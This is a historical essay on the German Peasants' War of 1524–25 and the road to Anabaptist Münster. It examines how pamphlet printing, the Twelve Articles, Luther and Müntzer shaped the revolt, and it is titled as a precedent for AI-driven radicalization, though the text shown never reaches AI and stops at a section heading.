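# The German Peasants' War and Anabaptist Münster as Precedents for Radicalization Driven by AI

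## Luther's reform and the pamphlet press before 1525

The German Peasants' War of 1524–25 was the largest popular rising in western Europe before the French Revolution. In 1534 Anabaptists, reformers who baptized only believing adults, took over the city of Münster and held it until a siege ended their rule the next year. Both movements came out of the Reformation, which Martin Luther began in 1517 and which split the western Church, and both used the printing press. Did print turn Luther's reform into revolt, and if so, can we infer from that how AI will affect radical movements now?

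### The Empire, its peasants and Luther

The Holy Roman Empire covered what is now Germany and Austria and much of the land around them. Its emperor, from 1519 Charles V, had limited control. Princes, bishops and abbots held day-to-day power in their own territories, and some 65 imperial cities answered only to the emperor and governed themselves through councils, so a book that one ruler banned might still be on sale a day's walk away.

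Most people worked the land and owed dues to both the church and their lords. The tithe took roughly a tenth of the harvest, in principle for the upkeep of the church. Lords collected rents and fees and demanded days of unpaid labour. In the southwest many peasants were also serfs, owned by a lord. A serf needed permission to move away or to marry outside the lord's estate, and when a serf died the lord took a share of the serf's property. The historian Lyndal Roper (2025), in *How the German Peasants’ War Exposed 16th-Century Europe’s Fragile Foundations*, points out that serfdom was especially common under monasteries, convents and abbots. So the churchmen Luther attacked were often the peasants' owners. Lords also claimed woods, streams and common land that villagers thought God had given to everyone. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, names higher taxes, the return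 of compulsory labour and curbs on village self-government as the chief grievances of the early sixteenth century.

Luther was a friar and professor of theology at Wittenberg, a small, rather remote town in Saxony. In his Ninety-five Theses of 1517 he attacked the sale of indulgences, by which the Church remitted punishment for sin. By 1520 he was denying that popes, monks or priests stood any closer to God than other Christians, and the pope excommunicated him. In 1521 Charles V called him before the Diet at Worms, an assembly of the Empire's rulers, and told him to take back his books. Luther refused unless someone could convince him from Scripture that he was wrong. The Edict of Worms then outlawed him and banned his writings.

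Other people could take two of Luther's ideas further than he wanted. One was that Scripture is the highest authority, so a pope or a council can be wrong and a layman with a Bible can show it. The other was the priesthood of all believers, the doctrine that every baptized Christian has the same standing before God and that the clergy hold an office but no higher rank. Neither idea by itself concerns rent or serfdom. To apply them there, a reader has to add that Scripture also settles what a lord may demand, a claim Luther rejected.

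It was easy to apply Luther's idea of freedom to serfdom. The German edition of his *The Freedom of a Christian* (1520) had the word "freedom" on its cover. Luther's supporters later argued that he had meant spiritual freedom, but Roper observes that for a serf, freedom also meant an end to serfdom. Roper even calls the Peasants' War unthinkable without Luther's ideas. That doesn't explain how a serf in a Swabian village would have come across them.

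### How the pamphlet trade worked

Johann Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, nearly seventy years before Luther's quarrel with the Church began. The Church had been one of the printers' best customers, ordering liturgical books and printed indulgences. The historian Thomas Kaufmann argues in *Printing Pressure* (2022) that it took a second generation, who had grown up with print, to exploit what it could do.

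Above all, they exploited the pamphlet, a short, cheap, unbound work, usually in German, that printers made for quick sale and buyers often read aloud. The church historian David Bagchi (2016), in *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion*, describes the typical pamphlet as about eight inches by six, with 16 pages or fewer. Pamphlets needed neither good type nor good paper, so a small workshop that could not have managed a serious book could produce them fast. They were light and easy to carry unnoticed. According to *Flugschriften als Leitmedien reformatorischer Öffentlichkeit*, a German handbook chapter, craftsmen and reasonably well-off peasants could afford them.

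Historians can count the editions that survive, but they can only estimate the number of copies. An edition is all the copies printed from one setting of type. Bagchi gives 275 editions of Luther's works for 1520 and 390 for 1523, two years after the ban. For pamphlets by all authors, the historian Hans-Joachim Köhler put the total between 1520 and 1526 at over 11,000 printings and more than 11 million copies, or about a thousand copies per printing. Nearly three quarters of pamphlets were in Latin in 1519, but by 1521 the proportions of Latin and German had reversed.

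Luther dominated this market. Between 1518 and 1525 printers put out 1,465 German printings and reprintings of his works. Andreas Karlstadt, a more radical Wittenberg colleague, came next with 125. Thomas Müntzer, the preacher who would join the rebels in Thuringia, had 18. Some of the gap may be an accident of survival, since later collectors preferred famous names, but it is hard to believe that all of it is. Volume of print looks like a poor guide to what people would fight for, given that the author who filled the bookstalls opposed rebellion. (A reader could of course find more in Luther than Luther had put there.)

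Texts mostly spread by reprinting. Carting paper across the Empire was expensive and there was no copyright, so a printer in another town would get one copy, reset it and sell the new edition without asking the author. In 1524 Luther began marking authorized editions with an elaborate woodcut device that was hard to copy. In a foreword the next year, he complained that printers worked so hastily that he no longer recognized his own books when they came back to him. Luther had started the movement, but he could not control the wording of his own texts, let alone what people concluded from them.

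Censorship was uneven. Many cities passed ordinances to back up the Edict of Worms and enforced them strictly, but rulers applied the Edict to suit their own side in the religious dispute. Strasbourg's evangelical council used it against a Catholic printer, and Duke Georg of Saxony used it against evangelical printers in Leipzig and Dresden. About half of all pamphlets left out the author, printer, place or date, partly for safety. In 1527 the Nuremberg printer Hans Hergot was executed at Duke Georg's instigation for a pamphlet describing a society with communal property. Luther had earlier had Hergot prosecuted for printing falsified copies of his New Testament.

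Competition between printers, by contrast, encouraged Protestant printing. In *Media, markets and institutional change*, the economists Dittmar and Seabold found more Protestant printing in cities where more firms were competing when Luther first circulated his arguments in 1517. Lively cities might simply have had more printers and more appetite for reform, so in *New media and competition* Dittmar and Seabold looked at changes in competition caused by printers' deaths, which were unrelated to local demand. The relationship held.

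### Readers and listeners

Perhaps one person in twenty could read, or one in ten on the higher estimates, and most readers lived in towns. Some historians think these estimates are too low. Mark Edwards puts the output of the early 1520s at about six million pamphlets for 12 million people, which would be five to ten copies per reader, and it is unclear who would have bought so many. Still, nobody thinks that most peasants could read a pamphlet.

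The Australian historian Robert Scribner did much to explain how the reform message reached people who read badly or not at all. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Spreading the word* summarizes his research from the 1970s, which found that the message spread through images, songs, plays, communal rituals, and preaching in streets and saloon bars. In *For the Sake of Simple Folk* (1981, reissued 1994), Scribner analysed the broadsheets, picture books and title pages that propagandists made for this audience. A well-known example is the *Passional of Christ and Antichrist* (1521), in which Lucas Cranach's workshop set scenes from the life of Christ beside scenes from the life of the pope. One pairing, which a viewer can understand with very little text, shows Christ carrying his cross and the pope riding in a litter.

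Pamphlets drew on speech, and people spread their contents aloud. Many were sermons that had already been preached, or dialogues written in the rhythm of spoken German. Pedlars summarized the pamphlets they sold in short songs. In Basel's taverns, people seem to have preached impromptu from books, and supporters of reform claimed that one heard better sermons in taverns than in churches.

It is harder to say how common any of this was. Andrew Pettegree, a historian of the book, doubts that reading aloud was widespread, because literate and illiterate people kept their social distance. Many woodcuts also make little sense to a viewer who does not know the accompanying text or the Bible story they depict. Preachers, who could read a pamphlet and explain it to villagers, are probably the best-documented link between the press and everyone else. Scribner collected biographies of 176 Protestant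 preachers active in Germany up to about 1550. Three quarters had been to university, yet about half came from artisan or poor families.

Some thirty pamphlets of the period appeared under the names of peasants, but the historian Miriam Chrisman believes educated clerics wrote them. Pamphlets are therefore good evidence of what reformers wanted country people to think, but much weaker evidence of what country people thought.

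### Did the press cause the Reformation?

The historian Bernd Moeller summed up the strong view of print's role as "without printing, no Reformation". Its fullest defence is Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Eisenstein called print both a precondition of the Reformation, because a priesthood of all believers needs books that all believers can get, and a precipitant, because print turned an obscure theologian's protest into a European affair. The obvious supporting evidence is the fate of earlier reformers. John Wyclif in England and Jan Hus in Bohemia made many of the same complaints a century or more earlier, without presses, and the authorities crushed their movements or confined them to isolated sects.

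A. G. Dickens mocked this style of argument as "Justification by Print Alone", a play on Luther's doctrine of justification by faith alone. The political theorist Matthias Riedl (2021) makes a more philosophical objection in *Creativity in the Early Reformation Period*. Riedl grants that Eisenstein called the press "an" agent of change, not "the" agent, but complains that the book treats the press as cause and society as effect throughout. Riedl argues that machines create nothing, and that people create a new order by finding the words that call it into being. Riedl's main example is Müntzer. The same presses had printed indulgences a few years earlier, which supports Riedl's case by showing that the technology did not determine the message.

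The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Riedl's account concerns where the content came from, while Eisenstein's claim about preconditions concerns how far and how fast it could spread. Someone can accept Riedl's whole account of language and still think that Luther without printers would have ended like Hus. The economists Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find that causation also ran the other way, with the Reformation doing a great deal to promote printing in the vernacular. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, think print was crucial in Germany in Luther's early years but question whether the German pattern fits other countries.

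### Cities with presses

The economist Jared Rubin analyzed data on European cities in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) and concluded that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

The design has to address two problems. The first is reverse causation, since a city that had turned Protestant might attract printers. Rubin therefore counts only presses that existed by 1500, well before Luther was known. The second is that something else, such as literacy, might explain both the press and the religion. A simple comparison can mislead. In the raw figures, cities with presses were if anything less likely to turn Protestant. Presses clustered in large cities and bishops' seats, where the old Church was strong.

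Rubin's answer is to use distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's apprentices and partners guarded the recipe for casting metal type, so printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, and nearby cities got presses early partly by luck of location. The calculation has two stages:

- Press = a + b × (distance to Mainz) + controls
- Probability of being Protestant = Φ(c + d × (predicted press) + controls)

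The controls include population, a university, a bishop, political independence, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, the other main centre of reform. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and *d* is the effect of the press. The second stage uses only the part of printing that geography predicts, so local literacy should no longer distort the result.

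Rubin's 2012 working version shows how much the results depend on using distance from Mainz in the estimate. Without it, early presses were associated with an increase of 9.4 points by 1560 and 11.0 by 1600, and with no reliable effect in 1530. With it, the figures are 52.1 points for 1530, 43.6 for 1560 and 28.7 for 1600. Rubin's explanation is that the Church's own heavy use of print had been hiding the effect. That is plausible, and Rubin also checks that distance from Mainz does not predict which cities had bishops or grew faster. But the larger estimates depend on the assumption that closeness to Mainz inclined cities towards Luther only through the press. An alternative estimation method in the appendix gives a slightly negative, statistically insignificant result for 1600. Early presses probably helped the Reformation, but the size of their effect is much less certain than these precise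 figures imply.

Later work, some of it co-authored by Rubin, has added other channels. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020) covers 300 cities of the Empire and uses records of Luther's letters, his visits and the home towns of Wittenberg students up to the end of 1522, before any city had formally adopted reform. Of the cities with some personal tie to Luther, 36 per cent were Protestant by 1530, against 6 per cent of the rest. After adjustment for presses, local printing of Luther's works and many other factors, a letter from Luther was associated with an increase of 13.6 percentage points, a visit with 18.6 and a student at Wittenberg with 9.7. Luther did not pick his contacts at random, so some of this may reflect towns that were already sympathetic to him.

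Becker and colleagues' comparison of two neighbouring towns on Lake Constance is more persuasive than the averages. Konstanz and Überlingen were both free imperial cities of similar size, and neither had a press in 1500. Konstanz even had a Catholic bishop. But Konstanz had exchanged letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, came home, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the council. Konstanz adopted the Reformation in 1527. Überlingen had no such group, burned Luther's books and stayed Catholic. Becker and colleagues conclude that printing cannot explain why some places adopted the Reformation early and others did not, and that personal ties and trade routes together explain it better.

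Wurpts, Corcoran and Pfaff, in *The Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe*, also find that reform spread through connections between towns of the Hansa, the northern trading league. Cantoni (2011), in *Adopting a New Religion*, finds that territories further from Wittenberg were less likely to convert. Becker, Pfaff and colleagues (2023), in *Competing social influence in contested diffusion*, compare Luther's network of contacts with that of Erasmus, the humanist scholar who opposed the break with Rome. They find that the opposing side suppressed reform only after reform had begun to spread.

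All of these studies measure whether a place became Protestant, not whether its people revolted. A city usually adopted the Reformation when its council brought in sympathetic preachers, abolished the clergy's privileges and took over Church property. About 50 of the 65 imperial cities adopted it at least for a time, and the council normally stayed in charge throughout. The rebels of 1524–25 included townspeople and miners, but most were villagers, whom a data set of cities leaves out. Even *The Long-Run Effects of Popular Uprisings* (Wahl 2025), a statistical study of the Peasants' War itself, deals with the damage the war did to later urban growth and not with print as a cause. Kaufmann does give print a central part in the war, arguing that it turned many local revolts into one event, but that claim has to be tested against what the rebels themselves printed.

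## The Twelve Articles and the Peasants' War of 1525

The rebels' most successful publication was the Twelve Articles, a list of demands from Upper Swabia, the region between the Danube and Lake Constance. *Der Bauernkrieg* (Kaufmann, 2024) treats the printing of the Articles and a second text from the same meeting as the event that set off the Peasants' War. If print turned local revolts into one war, there should be evidence of it in the history of the Articles.

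### From village complaints to a printed list

Around Christmas 1524 peasants began meeting at Baltringen, a village near Ulm, and within weeks they had a band of nearly 10,000. In mid-February they gave about 300 complaints to the Swabian League, an alliance of cities, monasteries, knights and princes that was supposed to keep the peace in the region. Thirty survive, according to Blickle's *Bauernkrieg in Oberschwaben*. Some complaints came from individuals, some from villages and some from all the subjects of one lord. The peasants of Mittelbiberach wanted back their old right to help make the rules for woods and fields. Those of the monastery of Schussenried wanted no lord except God.

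The League proposed to send the complaints to the Imperial Chamber Court, the highest in the Empire. Huldrich Schmid, the captain of the Baltringen band, refused and asked for divine law instead. The League's envoys asked who would pronounce it, since God would be slow to come down from heaven and hold a hearing. Schmid answered that he would have priests pray for learned, pious men who could judge the dispute by Scripture. This exchange comes from Johannes Kessler, a chronicler in distant St. Gallen, so the wording may not be exact. Schmid's appeal to divine law, made before the Articles existed, was a large step because a claim that Scripture forbids an abbot's fees concerns every lord who charges such fees, not just that abbot.

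Sebastian Lotzer, a journeyman furrier from Memmingen who served as the Baltringen band's clerk, turned the complaints into a programme. He was an ardent follower of Luther and had already published pamphlets. One modern collection, which heads the Articles *Grievances and Demands*, dates his draft to between 27 February and 1 March 1525 and credits the preamble to Christoph Schappeler, Memmingen's reforming preacher. Schappeler's share is disputed. The Bavarian culture portal bavarikon lists his help only as a possibility, and Rahel Micklich's introduction to the Oxford edition of Luther's *Against the Bands of Peasants* (2025) notes that Kaufmann is sceptical of it.

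On 7 and 8 March some fifty delegates from the Baltringen, Allgäu and Lake Constance bands met in a Memmingen guildhall. The Allgäu men wanted to use force, while the Baltringen men still hoped to negotiate. Either then or a week later, the delegates agreed on the common list, the Twelve Articles. They also adopted a Federal Ordinance, which joined the three bands in a Christian Union. An Augsburg printer published the Articles that same month, and printers in other towns reprinted them.

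Rebels elsewhere changed the text to suit themselves. In the Odenwald, further north, they revised it lightly and added a clause that left existing lordship in place until a general reform of the Empire. The counts of Hohenlohe had to swear to this version, and the governor of the archbishopric of Mainz accepted it too. It was milder than the original, which shows that people can copy and adapt a radical text without making it more radical.

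### The demands

In the first article, Lotzer asks that every community choose its own pastor and be able to dismiss him if he behaves badly. In the second, the peasants agree to keep paying the grain tithe but want the community to collect it, pay the pastor from it and give the rest to the poor. They refuse to pay the small tithe, a further levy on livestock, arguing that God made cattle for everyone's use.

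In the third article, the peasants reject serfdom on the grounds that Christ redeemed everyone with his blood, the lowly and the great alike. They add that they still want authority and will obey their rulers in everything proper to a Christian. Most of the remaining articles are about land and dues. The peasants want to hunt, fish and gather firewood, and to get back the common meadows that individuals had taken. They want limits on labour services, rents that a holding can bear, and judgment by the old written law. They also want to abolish the heriot, the payment a lord took when a serf died.

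Several demands come with conditions. A lord who can document that he bought a fishing right may keep it, provided he uses it in a brotherly way. Lords should appoint honourable men to inspect overburdened farms and set a fair rent. Even on serfdom, the peasants expect to be released "unless it should be shown from the gospel that we are serfs".

The twelfth article extends that condition to the whole list. The peasants promised to drop any article that someone proved from Scripture to be against the word of God. This put the burden of proof on the lords and allowed them to argue only from Scripture. The peasants also reserved the right to add further demands based on Scripture. Blickle sees the real explosive force in this right, since Scripture might justify any number of new articles.

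The Memmingen delegates needed a judge, so they drew up a list of suitable theologians, which included Luther and his colleague Philipp Melanchthon but no leading Catholic. An Augsburg printer apparently put the list at the back of the wrong pamphlet, the Federal Ordinance.

Historians disagree about how well Lotzer's list represented the villages. Gerd Schwerhoff, whose history of the war Micklich quotes at length in the Luther edition, found strikingly few complaints about religion in the narrow sense. In Schwerhoff's view, theology mostly supplied a frame for material demands over serfdom, hunting, wood and dues, and free preaching was prominent partly because Schmid cared about it. Roper argues that Lotzer did not invent the theology, because peasants had already applied it to their lords while drawing up their complaints. Each view may be true of different villages, but some 270 of the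 300 Baltringen complaints are lost, so it is hard to say which was more usual there. Still, most villagers probably would not have put first the article that heads the printed list.

### Twenty-five thousand copies

Kaufmann counts 24 editions of the Articles, the modern edition of Lotzer gives 25, and Blickle counts 28 in two months. Part of the difference may come from what is being counted. For example, Migl (2001), in *Die 12 Artikel der Bauernschaft von 1525*, counts 24 reprints, which makes 25 editions with the original.

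Historians also cannot be sure that all the editions have been found. Claus's standard bibliography, *Der deutsche Bauernkrieg im Druckschaffen der Jahre 1524-1526* (1975), warned that its figures for editions and copies were provisional. Most editions of the Articles survive in very few copies. Migl describes one from Reutlingen that is known from a single copy, and suggests that hardly anyone would have thought to keep one after the defeat. Other editions could easily have disappeared.

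The number of copies is more uncertain still, because it comes from a multiplication:

- Copies = number of editions × average print run

Migl guesses that the Reutlingen printer produced 800 or 1,000 copies. The usual total of 25,000, which Malcolm Gaskill repeats in the London Review of Books without a caveat, assumes 25 editions of 1,000 each. The total would be 19,200 with 24 editions of 800, and 28,000 with 28 editions of 1,000. If the average run was 500, 24 to 28 editions would make 12,000 to 14,000 copies.

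Roper puts the number of people who joined the revolt at well over 100,000 at its height, perhaps many more. That makes at most about one copy for every four rebels, and lords, town councillors and theologians had copies too. More rebels than that could have known the demands, since one literate preacher could explain them to a village. But Roper also finds that the movement acknowledged the Articles everywhere, even where rebels did not know exactly what was in them. For those rebels, the Articles must have been more a symbol than an argument. Other people did study the text. Someone noted a price of two pfennigs on the Reutlingen copy, and its owner or another early reader underlined passages and wrote in the margins.

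### The war

The revolt began six months before the Baltringen peasants first met. In June 1524 the peasants of Stühlingen, near the Swiss border, rebelled after their countess ordered them to gather snail shells in the middle of the harvest. They chose an experienced mercenary, Hans Müller of Bulgenbach, as captain and later sent the Imperial Chamber Court a complaint in 62 articles. By the end of the year the unrest had reached the Black Forest. Over the winter, according to Roper's *Emotions and the German Peasants' War of 1524–6*, peasants visited one another, often at night, and began to join forces with neighbours under other lords.

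In the spring the bands grew into armies of thousands, which moved from monastery to monastery, partly to find food. The League was slow to respond because it could not hire enough soldiers until mercenaries came home from the emperor's victory at Pavia in Italy, and because some of the cities' troops refused to march against peasants who might be their relatives.

Gaskill reports in the London Review of Books that the rebels attacked about a third of all monastic houses, and destroyed more than fifty monasteries and nearly three hundred castles around Würzburg and Bamberg alone. They wrecked altars, burned libraries and assaulted nuns and priests. Invitations to join their brotherhood could come with a threat. One commander told the people of Bietigheim that if they stayed away, his men would come to them, and they would not be laughing.

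Yet for most of the war the rebels humiliated their lords without killing them. The notorious exception was Weinsberg, where on Easter Sunday, 16 April 1525, they captured 24 knights and their pages and stabbed them to death as they ran a gauntlet. Members of the same band disowned the killings. At Lauda castle, where rebels had threatened to do the same to the castellan, they debated, voted by raising a finger and let their prisoners go.

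By then the lords were winning. The League's cavalry killed or captured 4,000 peasants at Leipheim in April. At Weingarten the League's commander, Georg von Waldburg, was outnumbered by about 12,000 to 7,000 and chose to negotiate. The peasants agreed to dissolve the Christian Union in return for talks. This freed his army to march on Württemberg, where it crushed the rebels at Böblingen on 12 May. The princes defeated the Thuringian rebels at Frankenhausen three days later, and the Duke of Lorraine defeated the Alsatian rebels at about the same time. The last Allgäu rebels surrendered in July, but fighting near Salzburg continued into the summer of 1526. Reprisals followed the battles, and in Kitzingen the local margrave blinded 62 citizens.

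Roper estimates that the lords' forces killed between 70,000 and 100,000 peasants, perhaps one per cent of the population of the war area, in just over two months. Kaufmann gives about 100,000 victims, and *Down with the Ox Tax!*, Marshall's review of Roper's book, gives the same number as an upper limit. These figures are rough, since most of the records come from the lords' archives, and Kaufmann points out that their clerks dwelt on the cruelty of peasants and passed over the slaughter of thousands in a few words. The toll is also hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates of participation, a little over 100,000, because most participants would then have died. Either many more people joined or the estimate of the dead is too high.

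### Luther's answer

Luther, whom the peasants had named as a judge, ruled against them. In *Admonition to Peace*, his reply to the Articles, he allowed that they could appeal to natural law against injustice, but not to Christ, because a Christian suffers wrong and does not fight it. However good their cause, they should "leave the name of Christian out of it". He finished the reply by mid-April, and a Wittenberg printer issued it in the last week of the month, about six weeks after the Articles came out. By then rebels had killed the knights at Weinsberg and the League had won its first battles.

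Claus found that no press in Wittenberg, where Luther lived, printed the Articles. This restraint made little difference elsewhere, and printers in Erfurt alone produced four editions. The peasants had used Luther's gospel, his authority and even his name to support demands he rejected, and his only recourse was to publish more.

From 16 April to 6 May, Luther travelled through Thuringia preaching against the uprising, and met with threats and mockery. He then wrote the short text now usually known as *Against the Bands of Peasants*. In it he complains that the rebels had forgotten their offer to accept instruction, urges anyone who can to "stab, strike, and strangle" them, and says that whoever dies doing so dies in obedience to God.

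Luther meant this as an addition to *Admonition to Peace*, and the Wittenberg printer published the two together under a title that set the violent "other peasants" apart from the Swabians, though the text itself attacks "the peasants" without that distinction. Readers of both would see that Luther had first urged a settlement and then, once fighting broke out, called on the authorities to end it. But Hieronymus Emser, a Catholic theologian at the Dresden court who ran a press hostile to Luther, printed the addition alone. Other printers did too, including some who were not Luther's enemies. The Oxford edition of Luther counts 21 editions of the addition alone and two that kept the original pairing.

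Kaufmann argues that only this separation made Luther look like an extremely fickle author who could be held to account for thousands of deaths. The dates support him on the deaths, since the pamphlet was probably in print by 10 May, five days before Frankenhausen, too late to have set the princes' armies in motion. Schwerhoff is less forgiving, and notes that Luther himself had a habit of reprinting his opponents' texts with his own commentary. The printers changed the context in which the pamphlet appeared, but Luther wrote the call to kill, and some of his friends in Wittenberg also objected to it. One reader who seems to have agreed with him still had reservations about the tone, and wrote "gemach", roughly "slowly", next to the passage on smashing and stabbing in a Nuremberg copy now in Oxford. Luther defended the pamphlet in an open letter that July and retracted nothing.

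### Was the war a media event?

Kaufmann's book, subtitled *Ein Medienereignis* ("A Media Event"), argues that people used media to start and stage the Peasants' War, and that it would not have happened without the rapid printing of the Articles and the Federal Ordinance and the reactions they provoked. Kaufmann bases this on about 250 printed works and admits that the peasants' own voice is very seldom heard in them.

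The printed Twelve Articles could not have started the revolt, because the Stühlingen peasants rose nine months before anyone printed them. All three Upper Swabian bands had organized by the end of February 1525, and they wrote the Articles because they had organized. More plausibly, earlier print prepared people to revolt. For two or three years, pamphlet covers had shown sturdy peasants standing up for the gospel. In October 1524 the villagers of Wendelstein told their new pastor that he was their servant and they would give the orders, and a Nuremberg printer published the contract as a model for other communities.

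Kaufmann, however, is making a claim about the war as a whole, which he regards as more than the sum of the regional revolts. His best evidence is the comparison with earlier risings. The Bundschuh conspiracies between 1493 and 1517 and the Poor Conrad revolt in Württemberg, a decade before the war, stayed regional, and none drew nearly as many people. In 1525, rebels in Thuringia, Alsace, Franconia and eastern Switzerland all based their demands on one list from Memmingen. It is hard to see how they could have done so within a few weeks without printers.

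Comparing the Peasants' War with the earlier Bundschuh revolts can't isolate the effect of print. Presses existed during both, but by 1525 Germany also had a mass market in pamphlets and had Luther, and the comparison can't separate the two. The thesis that the war could not have happened without print also risks being true by definition, if "the Peasants' War" means the event that people fought out in print across the Empire. The interesting question is how many fewer villages would have risen without print, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

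The 250 works fit the thesis poorly. Most came from supporters of the Reformation or criticized the peasants, as Fuchs (2026) points out in a review of *Der Bauernkrieg*, and Luther was the most printed author. The songs about the war circulated mainly after the fighting and warned people not to rebel again. Works like these could spread news of the revolt, but they are unlikely to have drawn people into it. Fuchs accepts that the war was probably the first major European event that the press followed and exploited in this way, but has reservations about the claim that print caused it, since personal contacts between leading rebels also spread the revolt from place to place.

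Roper objects more fundamentally that the literate few did not drive the war, which was a mass movement. People joined because a band of several thousand came past, because neighbours swore an oath of brotherhood, or because they were afraid to refuse. Schwerhoff warns against reading a programme for an equal society into remarks made in the heat of the moment, such as calls to kill all priests and nobles. If Roper and Schwerhoff are right, even the rebels' own pamphlets are a limited guide to why people marched.

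Still, Roper thinks the Articles helped quarrels with particular lords feed into a wider movement, and says that people could hold the printed copies and point to each demand and its proof from the Bible. So a weaker version of Kaufmann's thesis looks right, in which peasants first organized by talking and marching, and printers then gave bands that had never met a common set of demands.

Print probably had its largest effect on how people remembered the war. Catholic writers blamed Luther for the war, while Luther and his followers blamed the preacher Thomas Müntzer. Kaufmann argues that by blaming Müntzer, they gave him a historical stature far greater than his part in the war justified.

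## Thomas Müntzer and the Anabaptist rule of Münster

Thomas Müntzer has been blamed for the Peasants' War, but he fits poorly with the view that pamphlets caused it. He did not write the Twelve Articles, and hardly anyone could have read his last and angriest works, because the authorities seized them. Both he and the Anabaptists who took over Münster nine years after his death broke with Luther over the belief that God still spoke directly to people, which owed little to print.

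### Müntzer's break with Luther

Müntzer, a priest from Stolberg in the Harz, began as a supporter of Luther. By November 1521 he was in Prague, writing a statement he never published, which promised to pray to "no dumb God but to a speaking God". Luther taught that Christians could rely on God's promise of forgiveness in Scripture. Müntzer thought that people who took this from a book had only a borrowed faith. He believed real faith came after despair, when God spoke within the soul, and that the Bible could only bear witness to it. Micklich, in the Oxford edition of Luther, connects this disagreement with their politics. Luther expected Christians to suffer injustice in a world that would stay sinful, while Müntzer expected people whom God had changed inwardly to change the world.

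Müntzer's view also removed the check that the Swabian peasants had accepted when they offered to be corrected from Scripture. He quoted Scripture constantly, but he could dismiss any theologian who quoted it against him on the grounds that the theologian had only read it.

In 1523 Müntzer became pastor at Allstedt, a small Saxon town, and began holding services in German. The services drew crowds, including people from outside the town, and that September Count Ernst of Mansfeld forbade his subjects to attend. According to Drummond's *Some of his letters and other works*, Müntzer threatened to attack the count in print, saying that if he were forced to publish, he would treat the count a thousand times worse than Luther had treated the pope.

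On 13 July 1524 Müntzer preached at Allstedt castle before Duke Johann, brother of the Elector of Saxony. His text was the king's dream in the Book of Daniel, in which a stone from a mountain smashes a great statue. Interpreters usually took the statue to stand for four empires, ending with Rome. Müntzer added a fifth, the Holy Roman Empire, and told the duke that poor laymen and peasants saw the stone much more clearly than the princes did. He also defended the view that God communicates through dreams and visions, and proposed himself as the princes' spiritual guide. He was still asking rulers to lead the change, though he had warned the Elector in October 1523 that princes who obstructed the gospel would lose the sword to the people.

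Twelve days after the sermon, he proposed a league of common people and pious officials. It was to be used only for self-defence, and members would still have to pay their dues. The princes did not accept his guidance, and he left Allstedt in August.

### Nine pamphlets and a lost battle

In *Müntzer's Published Works*, Drummond lists nine printed works, all from between July 1523 and December 1524. Most are less inflammatory than Müntzer's reputation suggests. In the first, an open letter, he told his "dear brothers" in Stolberg to avoid untimely uproar, and complained that they talked boldly when drunk and were cowards when sober. Three were church services or explanations of them. Printers reissued one of these, a guide to the Allstedt service, four times, twice in 1523 and once each in 1525 and 1526. When inspectors from Wittenberg visited Allstedt in 1533, they were horrified to find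 the congregation still using Müntzer's service book.

The two attacks on Luther that made Müntzer's break with him public fared much worse. Müntzer went to Nuremberg in the autumn of 1524 to have them printed. His associate Hans Hut arranged for Hans Hergot's apprentices to print about 500 copies of the first. About 100 had already gone to Augsburg when Nuremberg's authorities confiscated the other 400. In December, officials raided another workshop in search of a pamphlet by Karlstadt, found Müntzer's second attack by chance, seized it and jailed the printer. According to the thesis *Reformation Nuremberg*, the city's printers produced at least 118 pamphlets in 1524 and 1525, so the council was not suppressing pamphlets in general. Only about 100 copies of Müntzer's two fiercest works got out in total, compared with thousands of copies of the Twelve Articles.

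Those hundred copies can hardly explain the rising in Thuringia. In March 1525 Müntzer and another preacher, Heinrich Pfeiffer, overthrew the town council of Mühlhausen and set up an "Eternal Council". In late April, with much of the south already in revolt, Müntzer sent his old parishioners in Allstedt a famous letter urging them to fight while the fire was hot and asking them to contact the Mansfeld miners. He used sermons, oaths and messengers to organize people in towns where many already knew him.

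By 12 May Müntzer was with the rebels at Frankenhausen, and wrote to Count Ernst that God had ordered the count's removal from his throne. Drummond suspects that Müntzer hoped to provoke Ernst into attacking before the other princes arrived. Ernst did not attack early, and on 15 May the princes' army killed between 5,000 and 7,000 people at Frankenhausen and took Müntzer prisoner. His captors obtained a confession, which Drummond does not entirely trust, and had him beheaded later that month.

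The Wittenberg presses now printed a great deal about Müntzer. That May, Luther's supporter Johann Agricola published one of Müntzer's letters, which included a commentary on a psalm, to expose his teaching. In the summer Melanchthon issued a history of Müntzer, which the Oxford edition of Luther describes as part of a publishing counter-offensive. Müntzer was a convenient target for Lutherans who needed someone else to blame for the war, because he was a dead heretic who had attacked Luther personally. About 94 letters to and from Müntzer survive, some of them because Lutherans kept them as evidence of his wickedness. Many more people probably learned about him from his enemies' publications than from his own.

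Exaggerated accounts of Müntzer continued after the quarrel ended. Friedrich Engels turned the villain into a revolutionary hero in 1850, and East Germany later put his portrait on a banknote. Neither picture fits Müntzer very well, because he told his league to keep paying its dues.

### Adult baptism and Hoffman's prophecies

Hans Hut later became an Anabaptist leader and was one of the few direct links between Müntzer and the new movement. "Anabaptist" means "rebaptizer" and was their opponents' name for them. The Anabaptists thought they were baptizing people for the first time, because a baby cannot believe anything and so cannot receive a real baptism. In 1533 the preachers of Münster defined baptism as a dipping in water that the candidate "desires and receives as a true sign" of having died to sin.

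Adult baptism alarmed rulers because infant baptism made everyone born in a place a member of the same church. If baptism required a decision, the church would contain only those who chose it. Many Anabaptists also refused to swear oaths, which cities relied on to bind their citizens. Charles V issued a decree against them in 1528, and in 1529 the Diet of Speyer made rebaptism punishable by death throughout the Empire. Most Anabaptists hid, moved away or went to their deaths without fighting back.

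Melchior Hoffman, a furrier and Lutheran lay preacher, encountered Anabaptist ideas in Strasbourg and carried them to East Friesland and the Netherlands around 1530. He added a prophecy that Christ would return in 1533 and that Strasbourg would be the New Jerusalem. After the authorities executed some of his Dutch followers, he told the rest to stop baptizing for two years. Strasbourg's council imprisoned him in 1533 for the rest of his life. With Hoffman in prison and the predicted date passing, Jan Matthijs, a baker from Haarlem, took over the Dutch movement (Orton, 2021, *The Munster Millenarians*). Matthijs resumed baptisms and sent out messengers in pairs.

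### How the Anabaptists won Münster

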